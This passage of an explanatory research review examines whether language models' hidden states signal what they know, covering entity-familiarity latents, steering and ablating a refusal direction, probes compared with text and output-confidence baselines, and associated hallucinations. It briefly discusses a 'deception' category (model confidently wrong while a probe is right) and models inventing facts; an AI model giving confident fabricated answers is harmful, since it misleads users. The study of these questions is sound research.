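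The latents might merely track how predictable the words are, since the second half of a famous name is easy to guess from the first. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found correlations of at most 0.067 between a latent's activation and the probability of the token. The highest figure came from the known-entity latent in the smaller Gemma, where a low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the latent is active on only 0.6% of tokens and so could not correlate strongly with predictability across all tokens. If this latent were simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens it marks are about 0.87 standard deviations more predictable than the others. The same calculation for Llama's known-entity latent gives less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Predictability may therefore explain part of the signal in Gemma, but it explains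 little of it in Llama.

### Changing the signal and counting refusals

To test whether these directions affect the answer or only accompany familiarity, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 100 questions about unknown entities of each type and counted refusals by matching stock phrases. They then steered the model by adding a multiple of a direction to its hidden states at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

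| Change to the model | Effect on refusals about unknown entities |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the unknown-entity direction | Refusals rise to almost 100% for all four types |
| Strengthen the known-entity direction | Refusals fall slightly |
| Remove the unknown-entity direction from the weights | Refusals fall sharply |

Strengthening the unknown-entity direction made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. The unmodified model refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but with the known-entity direction strengthened, it called him a professional baseball player and gave a date of birth, August 1, 1994.

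The steering vector was about twice as long as the hidden state it was added to, so the first two rows of the table show the directions' exaggerated effects. Removing the unknown-entity direction gives better evidence of how the model normally works. The researchers subtracted the component along that direction from every weight matrix that writes to the hidden state. The model could then no longer write to that direction, and it answered many more questions about entities it knew nothing about. Most of the new answers were presumably made up, because every attribute the model had given for those entities was wrong.

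The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, strengthening the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals. The autoencoders for Gemma were trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained as a chat assistant, yet their directions controlled refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that chat training reuses a familiarity signal already present in the base model.

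The same directions affect the extraction step of recall. Some attention heads in the upper layers extract attributes from names, such as "Clippers" and "Raptors" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to names, even known ones, and strengthening the known-entity direction increased it. In the larger Gemma, the top unknown-entity latent had a significantly larger effect than a random latent in only one of ten comparisons, though the second-ranked latent did in nine. Whether the model represents a name as known can therefore influence how much information reaches the end of the question, where many probes take their input.

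### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers replaced the model's feed-forward networks with an approximation made of 30 million features, which are similar to latents, and worked out which features raised or lowered the activity of others on a given prompt.

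The model completed the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The researchers had given it no information about such a person, and in ordinary text a sport usually follows those words. When they asked the question in a user's message to the assistant, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model refuses by default and answers when something in the question suppresses the refusal. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question, and these produce the apology. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

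Interventions supported most of this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it refuse the Jordan question, and most of the effects required activations far above normal. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

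These results agree with those from Gemma on the main point, that familiarity with a name suppresses refusal. They differ on how easily a model can be made to treat a name as known or unknown. Pushing Gemma towards "unknown" made it refuse a question about LeBron James, but activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude refuse one about Michael Jordan.

### A familiar name with the fact missing

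The default refusal can fail when the model recognizes a name but cannot recall the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it answered that it could not confidently name one.

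In the Karpathy question, several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers strongly inhibited these known-entity and known-answer features, the model eventually refused. They suggest that the name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal even though the model did not have the answer. The model then produced a plausible guess based on the information it did have, that Karpathy works on deep learning. This single case shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often.

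Recognising an entity, holding the requested fact and answering correctly are separate conditions. Suppose a user asks which military academy Napoleon attended, and a model wrongly answers "Saint-Cyr", the academy he founded. The model recognises Napoleon, and it may also hold the right fact, for example if it completes "Napoleon graduated from the" with "École Militaire". If the question were about an obscure French general of the twentieth century, "Saint-Cyr" would often be a correct guess, even if the model neither recognised the name nor held the fact. A signal for recognition would then be high for the wrong answer about Napoleon and low for the correct guess about the general. The Napoleon answer could also be an associated hallucination, a wrong answer driven by a strong learned link to the subject.

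Partly known entities are common. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, tested the smaller Gemma 2 on 3,669 players, films, cities and songs. For 1,865 of them, or 51%, the model recalled at least one attribute and failed on at least one other. Ferrando and colleagues' rule puts such an entity in the known group if two attributes are right and leaves it out of both groups if only one is. Their experiments therefore don't test whether the model can distinguish the facts it can recall about an entity from those it can't.

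Tamoyan and colleagues trained linear probes to make that finer distinction. The probes took as input the hidden state at the end of an incomplete statement, such as one about the director of *Inception*, and reached an AUROC of about 0.90 on held-out statements for both Gemma models. This suggests that hidden states carry information about the particular fact as well as the name.

The figure is not comparable with the lower ones from *No Answer Needed* because the labels are different. A fact counted as known if most of the right answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most probable, even if the model gave a different answer. It counted as forgotten if most of them ranked in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary. Facts between those extremes, presumably the hardest to classify, were left out. A probe could also score higher by learning that some relations are easier than others, without detecting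 anything specific to a given subject and relation. A stricter test would compare facts with the same relation and equally familiar subjects.

The fact-level signal also depended on context. Adding an unrelated sentence about a cat before the statement lowered the probe's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.79, while adding other facts about the same entity lowered it to 0.65. Tamoyan and colleagues suggest that the extra facts dilute the signal.

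### A readable signal need not control the answer

Even a signal tied to the question may have little effect on whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the chat version of an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, keeping only the questions it answered. They searched the hidden states just before the answer for latents that differed between right and wrong answers. The best one had an AUROC of 0.73 and was more active before wrong answers, but the model gave those answers anyway. In web text, this latent was active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown" and "under investigation", so it seems to represent missing information in general.

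Models also differ in how often they refuse. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether a panel of models recognised people's names. Refusals were common for little-known names and nearly absent for famous ones, but some models never refused and always produced a confident-looking biography. Those models may still have an internal signal for unfamiliar names, which a test of their outputs could not detect.

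A 2026 forum study of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct measured how well a probe could separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and how often the model abstained on the same questions. It used 2,338 answerable questions from sets such as TriviaQA and 1,031 that have no definite answer because they are, for example, subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A logistic-regression probe at the end of the question, at about layer 15 of 32, separated the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two groups, so always giving the same label scores 50%. The model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

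The study's counts show an even larger gap. The model also abstained on about 27% of the answerable questions. If abstaining counts as classifying a question as unanswerable, the model's balanced accuracy is about 48.5%, slightly below chance. On average, the unanswerable questions it answered were slightly further towards the unanswerable end of the internal direction than those it declined, so a weak signal doesn't explain its failure to abstain.

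Ferrando and colleagues found that the same model often refuses questions about unknown entities. One possible explanation for both results is that its refusals depend more on unfamiliar names than on whether a question has an answer. A question about the distant future may contain no unfamiliar names.

The forum study has several weaknesses. It tested one model, and a smaller language model judged whether each response was an abstention. Its author checked only 15 of those judgments by hand and agreed with all of them, but a judge that errs one time in ten would pass such a check about a fifth of the time. The unanswerable questions came from a different source than the trivia and differ in style, so the probe may have separated the two by their wording. Answerability also differs from the knowledge boundary, since many answerable questions lie beyond what an 8-billion-parameter model has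 learned, and answering a subjective question is not always a mistake.

The study also made no interventions, such as strengthening or removing the answerability direction, so it can't show whether the later layers use that direction when the model answers or abstains.

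## How much a probe adds to the question text and the model's own output

High probe accuracy does not prove that a model monitors its own knowledge, because a classifier may be as accurate without using the model's hidden state. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a probe on the hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the model would answer a question correctly. The model failed on 70% of the questions, so always predicting failure would be 70% accurate. A classifier that used only the question's subject area, a rough difficulty label and features of its text reached 80.0%, so the hidden state added 2.4 percentage points.

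A probe can also exploit the style of an answer, mistakes in the labels, or uncertainty that the output probabilities already show. Each of these possibilities needs its own control.

### Wording, topic and popularity

The figures above come from ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Test sets of this kind often mix easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The recent questions and the unanswerable ones are then almost the same group, and the year in the question identifies them. In ConfabQA, text features alone identified the recent questions with 95.2% accuracy. So that not all the hard questions are recent, the set includes 153 obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B got only a third of these right, although the answers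 were probably in its training data.

The study compares the probe with four text classifiers. One uses the words and word pairs in the question, and another uses simple features such as the question's length and any year it mentions. The third adds the subject area, and the fourth adds both the subject area and the difficulty label. The table gives the best of the four for each prediction.

| Prediction for Qwen3-1.7B | Questions | Best text classifier | Probe | Difference (points) |
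|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 784 | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, earlier events only | 296 | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure questions only | 153 | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, recent events only | 393 | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

The row for obscure questions is a rough control for popularity, since all their subjects are little known. The probe did slightly worse than the text classifier on these questions. With so few of them, the probe's accuracy varied by about six points between test folds, so the test could have missed a small real gain. Small gains for the probe are no more reliable, because the study takes the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four text classifiers. Popularity does not explain every result, though, since Gottesman and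 Geva's KEEN probe tracked accuracy better than page views did.

The hidden state added more for telling an upcoming refusal from an upcoming wrong answer. But the direction this probe learned mostly raises the scores of one word's forms. When the direction is converted into token scores, the top ten tokens are all forms of "as", and the model's refusals nearly always begin with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". The probe therefore seems to detect the word the model is about to write. Pushing the hidden state along this direction made almost every wrong answer start that way, but only about a third became refusals, and forcing the opening words produced the same share. A text classifier can't control for this, but generating one token would reveal much of the same information.

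Results for correctness also depend on the model. The study drew samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions. On Llama 3.2 3B, the probe beat the best text classifier by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA. On Qwen3-1.7B, the margins were 4.4 on PopQA and 9.6 on TriviaQA. Size is not the main reason for the gap between the models, since a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had a margin of only 5.8 on PopQA. Refusals don't account for most of the gap either. Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions, but without refusals its margins were still 20.8 on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA. Meta trained the Llama 3 models to decline questions that they would otherwise answer wrongly. The author suggests that this strengthened the signal, but did not test the idea by changing the training.

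Llama's margin might also shrink against a better text classifier, because counting words is a crude way to judge a question's difficulty. In *No Answer Needed*, a classifier on text embeddings beat every probe on TriviaQA.

### Answer style and faulty labels

A probe that reads a finished answer can rely on how the answer looks. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write the conclusions of logical arguments. They compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. Two large language models labelled each conclusion as correct or incorrect, agreeing on at least 99% of cases. With these labels, the answer-text classifier for a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.947 under a strict definition of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one. The probe scored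 0.818 and 0.837. Combining the two kinds of input gave no improvement.

The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which a measure of length or completeness detects easily. Moving the probe to the end of the prompt did not help, since a classifier using four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the prompt's length, beat every probe there on new kinds of argument. The hidden states may still have contained a signal about correctness, but this experiment could not isolate it.

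Labels can introduce the same problem. Villuri and colleagues first marked answers by their keyword overlap with the right conclusion. Such labels partly reflect an answer's length and wording, which a probe can pick up without detecting correctness. With these labels, the probe had an AUROC of 0.856 on new kinds of argument, and the answer-text classifier had 0.870. A probe can pass this kind of transfer test despite the flawed labels, because the new arguments are marked with the same error. When the judges labeled the answers instead, the share counted as strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

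Even a reasonable change of grader can alter a probe's measured lead. In ConfabQA, Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, and a stricter grader with web search agreed with 87% of those grades. With the stricter grades, the correctness probe's lead over the word-based classifier rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points, while the refusal probe's lead fell from 7.7 to 3.9. Each lead changed by 3.8 points, more than the 2.4 points that the hidden state had added for correctness.

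### Random labels as a check on the probe

A flexible probe can also learn the task itself, using the hidden state mainly to identify the input. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this called a control task. For a probe that predicts each word's part of speech, the experimenter assigns every word in the vocabulary a fixed random category and trains an identical probe to predict that category. Because the categories are random, the hidden states should not encode them, so a high score means that the probe can memorize each word's category. Hewitt and Liang subtract this score from the score on the real task and call the difference selectivity.

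Most questions in a correctness dataset appear only once, so researchers usually shuffle the right and wrong labels instead. Carmichael (2026) did this ten times for a probe on GPT-2 in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*. The probes trained on shuffled labels had an average correlation of 0.014 with the quantity they should predict, against 0.292 for the real probe. This rules out leaks between training and test data and similar faults in the procedure.

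A shuffling test does not rule out the other explanations. A probe that detects years or short answers will also fail on shuffled labels, because shuffling breaks the link between those cues and correctness. Carmichael adds that a selective probe may still give no information beyond the model's own output confidence.

### Confidence that the output already shows

Carmichael measured that overlap using predictions of ordinary text. At each position in a set of Wikipedia articles, a model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, so a high loss means the model gave that token a low probability. In the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, a linear probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.549 with the loss.

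Carmichael then controlled for output confidence (the probability of the model's most likely next token) and the length of the hidden-state vector. The method, partial correlation on ranks, uses linear regression to predict the ranks of both the probe's score and the loss from the ranks of the two controls, then correlates what the regressions leave unexplained. The correlation fell to 0.282. Output confidence accounted for almost the whole drop, since controlling for it alone gave 0.283. Across 13 models from six families, the two controls removed an average of 57.7% of the correlation.

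Some drop was inevitable because loss and confidence come from the same output distribution, and a model that puts 99% on one token usually has a low loss. Confidence is only one number from that distribution, and adding the distribution's entropy as a third control reduced the GPT-2 figure to 0.196. In another test, Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict loss from the final layer and added its prediction to the two original controls. This cut the partial correlation at GPT-2's best layer from 0.288 to 0.140, so a middle layer held some information that the network did not recover from the final layer. High loss is not the same as a factual error, because a sentence may have many good continuations and the model can reasonably give the author's choice a low probability.

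The partial correlation after controlling for confidence varied greatly between models. Pythia is a family of models in eight sizes, all trained on the same text. The two sizes with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had partial correlations of 0.105 and 0.106, while the other six ranged from 0.208 to 0.382. Llama 3.2 had 0.286 with 1 billion parameters and 0.091 with 3 billion. Qwen 2.5, also with 3 billion, had 0.263.

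Carmichael concludes that, for a given training method, the architecture determines whether the signal survives. The evidence for that is thin. The numbers of layers and heads vary together in the two low Pythia sizes, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The chance that two particular sizes out of eight would score lowest by luck is 1 in 28, and even that assumes they were picked in advance. The signal also fluctuates during training. For Pythia 1.4B, one of the two low models, it was 0.113 at step 32,000, 0.214 at step 64,000 and 0.106 at the end. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same numbers of layers and heads and the same hidden-state size, yet scored 0.313 and 0.093. So a result from one model doesn't reliably predict the result for another, whatever causes the differences.

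Llama 3.2 3B had one of the weakest signals in this study but the largest gain over question text in the ConfabQA study. This may be because the tasks differ and the ConfabQA study used the chat version of the model. Both results could also hold if Llama's hidden state contains much more information about its likely errors than the question text does, but its output confidence reflects most of that information too. The ConfabQA study did not compare the probe with output confidence.

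### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues built a task in which neither the style of the answer nor the quality of the labels can help the probe. Using an existing collection, they wrote out 30 patterns of logical argument in each of 20 subject areas. For each of the 600 arguments, the model is given the premises and a candidate conclusion and must answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 trials use the true conclusion, and the other half use a version with one change of meaning, usually an added or removed negation.

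Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. Changing the order of the two options made no difference. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The researchers tested each pattern of argument with a probe trained on the other 29 and chose the layer using only the training patterns.

They then looked at the answer margin, which is the model's output score for YES minus its score for NO. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. The margin needs no training, and it usually ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. But every margin was positive, so the model answered YES to every conclusion. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

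Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one has a margin of 2.4. The model answers YES to both. With a threshold of 2.93, about the value the researchers fitted, it would answer YES only to the valid one. They fitted only this number, using 29 patterns at a time and testing it on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin gave the same accuracy without any labels, but this relies on knowing that half of the conclusions are valid.

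| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the answer margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage in AUROC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

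The largest model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's for a different reason. In 113 of the 1,200 trials, the largest model's reply contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin avoids that problem.

The probe's advantage over the margin fell from 0.076 at 0.6B to 0.008 at 8B, partly because the task became easy for the larger models. At 0.6B, the margin puts 11.3% of the pairs in the wrong order and the probe 3.6%. At 8B the figures are 2.0% and 1.1%, so the probe still removes nearly half of the margin's ranking errors. The advantage at 8B may therefore not be as small on tasks that are hard for large models.

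The probe's high score also overstates how well the small model checks the logic. A probe on the candidate conclusion alone, without the premises, still had an AUROC of 0.817. Some false conclusions sound implausible on their own, especially those with an added negation. When an invalid conclusion used the same words as the true one but swapped the roles, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the probe with premises reached 0.915. This suggests that the model uses the premises, but that they matter little for many of the other false conclusions.

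The threshold's position also depends on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families, varying the wording of the question, the labels for the two answers and their order. In the 90 combinations where the labels had a natural meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). A threshold fitted to one wording worked less well with others. Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the small model's average margin almost exactly to zero and raised its accuracy to about 82%, but changed little in how it ranked the conclusions. Letting it write out its reasoning first raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any threshold on the original margins achieved.

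### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the probe with the margin helps explain why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases.

| Case | Answer margin | Probe | What could correct the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | A new threshold or a better prompt |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to the hidden states |
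| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing that a linear probe can read |

The small model is mainly miscalibrated on the logic task. There is also limited concealment, because the probe's extra 0.076 comes from information that is in the hidden states but not in the margin.

A second task removes plausibility as a cue. An ant starts at a known point and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the model must say whether a stated final position is right. Every false position is the true end point of another path, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether it is right. With four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. The researchers classify this as absent. With two or three moves, the AUROCs were 0.587 and 0.704. The probe's advantage of 0.118 was larger than on the logic task. This is the closest their experiments come to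 concealment, and it occurs where the model can do only part of the task.

"Absent" means only that a linear probe could not extract the information at the layers tested. Another failure fits none of the three cases. When the researchers asked for arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement. It ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

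### Hidden knowledge, and why probes and answers disagree

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already present in the output scores. That earlier work includes *Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), which argues that models hold factual knowledge their outputs do not reveal. According to Villuri and colleagues, Gekhman's team scored candidate answers to factual questions in two ways, from hidden states and from observable token probabilities, and found a relative gap of 40% in favour of the hidden states.

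The logic experiment does not refute that result. Its prompts contain all the necessary information and the model answers in one word, whereas a factual question requires the model to recall something from its parameters. The ant task results also suggest that a probe's advantage grows when a model is only partly competent, which may be common for facts near the knowledge boundary. A direct test would present the same factual candidates as YES-or-NO questions and use the same labelled examples to fit the probe and a threshold on the margin.

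*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) shows why probes and models should be compared with equal access to labels. The paper compares linear probes with direct questions on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using three sets of factual and science questions. For GPT-J, the probe was more accurate on all three: 62.5% against 61.8% on BoolQ, 88.6% against 84.1% on SciQ, and 71.0% against 50.4% on CREAK. But the probes had learned from labelled answers, while the models had no training for the task. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, its direct answers beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe still led by 1.7 points on BoolQ.

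Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the probe and the model's direct answer by how confident each method was. They use "confabulation" more narrowly than usual, for cases where the model's answer is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the probe does better on some questions and the direct answer on others. "Deception" refers to cases where both are confident and only the probe is right, and does not imply that the model intends to mislead. Such cases were rare except on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions.

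The direct answers also contained information that the probes missed. On SciQ, the probe alone gave 88.6% accuracy for GPT-J, and a weighted average of the probe and the direct answers gave 90.5%. GPT-J's direct answers were 50.4% accurate on CREAK, a dataset of true and false statements, which could result from a badly placed threshold. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per dataset and suspected that a better one would change the CREAK results substantially. They did not fit a new threshold, so some of the cases they call "deception" may be miscalibration.

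### Controls for a credible result

A study that claims a probe reads a model's knowledge of its own limits should report:

- the score of a strong text classifier trained on the same questions, with access to their wording, topic, dates and the popularity of their subjects;
- results on questions of similar difficulty, and on templates or argument patterns that the probe never saw in training;
- for a probe that reads finished answers, the score of a classifier that uses only their length, format and wording;
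- the score of the model's own output probabilities or answer margin, with any threshold fitted on the same labelled examples as the probe;
- results under a second, independent way of marking the answers;
- a test with shuffled labels, and a layer chosen without the test questions;
- results for models from more than one family.

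## Why some confident errors look like knowledge in the hidden states

A probe can pass all of these controls and still miss the errors that a model produces in the same way as its correct answers. Cheang and colleagues explain this with the link between Barack Obama and Chicago. Their example of a correct sentence says that Obama studied in Chicago, which is false, but he did teach law there. A model could therefore use the same link to complete "Barack Obama taught law in the city of" correctly and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" wrongly. If it does, the hidden states behind the two answers may be so similar that a probe can't tell which answer is false.

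### Sorting errors by blocking attention

Cheang and colleagues turned facts from Wikidata into 12,293 incomplete sentences about people, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". The missing fact was always a father, mother, spouse or date of birth, so the Obama and Chicago example was not part of the test. Two base models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, completed each sentence by greedy decoding.

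For every wrong answer, the researchers ran the model again with attention to the subject's name blocked. In the three-step account of recall, attention carries facts about the subject to the end of the prompt, so blocking it should change any answer that depends on those facts. They measured the change in the output probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking and M is their average, the divergence is

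JS = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the old and new token probabilities is 0 when nothing changes and at most 0.69 in natural-log units. With two candidate tokens, it is 0.37 when the probabilities change from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, but only 0.005 when they change from 50% and 50% to 40% and 60%.

The threshold was the average divergence over the model's correct answers. A wrong answer above it counts as an associated hallucination, and one below it counts as unassociated.

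| Model | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 | 14% |

These shares depend on the threshold, and a lower one would count more errors as associated. Because the threshold is an average, some correct answers also fall below it.

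The test shows that a wrong answer depends on the subject's name, but not that the model learned anything about that person. A model might guess that a man with an Italian name had a father called Giovanni. Blocking attention to the name would change that guess, even if the man never appeared in the training text. Such guesses should be common for obscure people, but associated errors were rare for obscure people, so these guesses probably make up few of the associated errors.

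### What follows from the sorting, and what doesn't

The way Cheang and colleagues define the groups guarantees some similarity between associated errors and correct answers. They call an error associated when blocking the subject changes the output about as much as it does for a typical correct answer. Attention carries a lot of information from the subject in both groups, which the researchers acknowledge is unsurprising given this definition.

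The sorting probably also selects for confidence. If a model spreads its probability over many possible names, blocking the subject often leaves a similar spread and a low divergence. If it puts 90% on one name, blocking the subject can change the distribution much more. Consistent with this, Cheang and colleagues found that output probabilities were concentrated for both correct answers and associated errors, and more evenly spread for unassociated errors. When answer probability fails to detect associated errors, this selection may be part of the reason.

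Other measurements depend less on the sorting. The researchers corrupted the hidden states at the subject's name and at the last token, one layer at a time, and found that both positions mattered for correct answers and for associated errors. They describe this as independent validation, but it is only partly independent for the subject's name, because those states can affect the output only through attention from later tokens, which the researchers blocked to do the sorting.

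The length of the hidden-state vector at the subject's name is better evidence because measuring it requires no intervention. In LLaMA, the vectors had about the same average length for associated errors as for correct answers at every layer, but were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors in layers 10 to 15. The researchers attribute this difference to how well the model learned the subject in training.

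The states at the last token also differ. By layer 25 of LLaMA's 32 layers, two states from the same group had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 for correct answers and for associated errors, but 0.5 for unassociated errors. When the states contain little information about the subject, they stay similar across people because the prompts are similar.

Cheang and colleagues then computed the silhouette coefficient, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to another group. A value of 1 means the groups are well separated, and 0 means they overlap. The coefficient was 0.397 for unassociated errors and correct answers, but 0.002 for associated errors and correct answers. The latter two groups therefore don't form separate clusters. They could still be separable, because the coefficient uses all 4,096 dimensions at once and a difference along one of them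 would barely affect it.

### Detection scores for the two kinds of error

To measure how well the probes detect errors, the researchers trained each one on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested it on 200 of each, with five random splits. The table also includes two methods that use only the model's outputs. One uses the answer's probability, and the other uses the agreement in meaning among five samples at temperature 0.7. All figures are AUROCs.

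| Input to the detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

A probe on the hidden state at the subject's name scored 0.65 and 0.91 for LLaMA. The paper's main table and appendix give different figures for this probe on Mistral, but both show the same large gap.

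At a threshold of 0.5, LLaMA's last-token probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. That is too many false alarms for most uses, but the probe still did better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72).

The score might be higher with a probe at a different layer or token. Cheang and colleagues read the last token in the final layer, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the best layer was near the middle of the network in most of their models. Orgad and colleagues got their best results at the exact answer token.

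Cheang and colleagues have also softened their conclusion. The first version of their paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025), claims that models encode only patterns of recall in their internal states, not truthfulness. The July 2026 version claims that hidden states "primarily reflect" recall. The weaker claim fits the data better, since a probe that could read nothing related to truth would have scored about 0.5 on associated errors, unless it used some other cue.

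### How a pooled score hides the failure

Associated errors are more common in answers about well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views and counted how many answers of each kind LLaMA gave.

| Popularity of subject | Correct | Associated | Unassociated | Associated share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
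| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

A model's error rate falls sharply as subjects become more popular, but the remaining errors are harder to detect. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, a test set full of obscure ones will make a probe look better than it would be in use.

A single AUROC for all errors can hide this because it weights each kind of error by its share of the total. For LLaMA, the overall AUROC is 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69, or about 0.89. For the most popular subjects, it is 0.71 × 0.93 + 0.29 × 0.69, or about 0.86. The share of associated errors nearly doubles, from 16% to 29%, but the overall AUROC falls by only about 0.03.

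This is an illustration, not a measured result, because 0.93 and 0.69 come from two probes trained separately, each on one kind of error. It also assumes that each probe works equally well at every level of popularity. A single probe trained on both kinds would probably do worse, because when the researchers mixed associated errors into the training set, the AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

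Out of 100 questions about the most popular subjects, LLaMA makes about 34 unassociated and 14 associated errors. If the probes miss 13% of the unassociated errors and 40% of the associated ones, as they do at a threshold of 0.5, then about 4.5 unassociated and 5.6 associated errors go unflagged. Associated errors are therefore 29% of all errors in this group but more than half of the unflagged ones. The same caution about separately trained probes applies here.

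### Training a model to refuse

If associated errors had an easily learned signature, a model should be able to learn to refuse the questions that produce them. Cheang and colleagues tested this by training LLaMA on 1,000 questions it had got wrong, each paired with one of ten stock refusals, and 1,000 it had got right, paired with its original answers. For one version of the model, the wrong answers were all unassociated errors, and for another they were all associated errors. The researchers then counted refusals on 200 new questions of each kind.

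After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions that had led to such errors. It refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly, so the training did not separate these two groups. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors.

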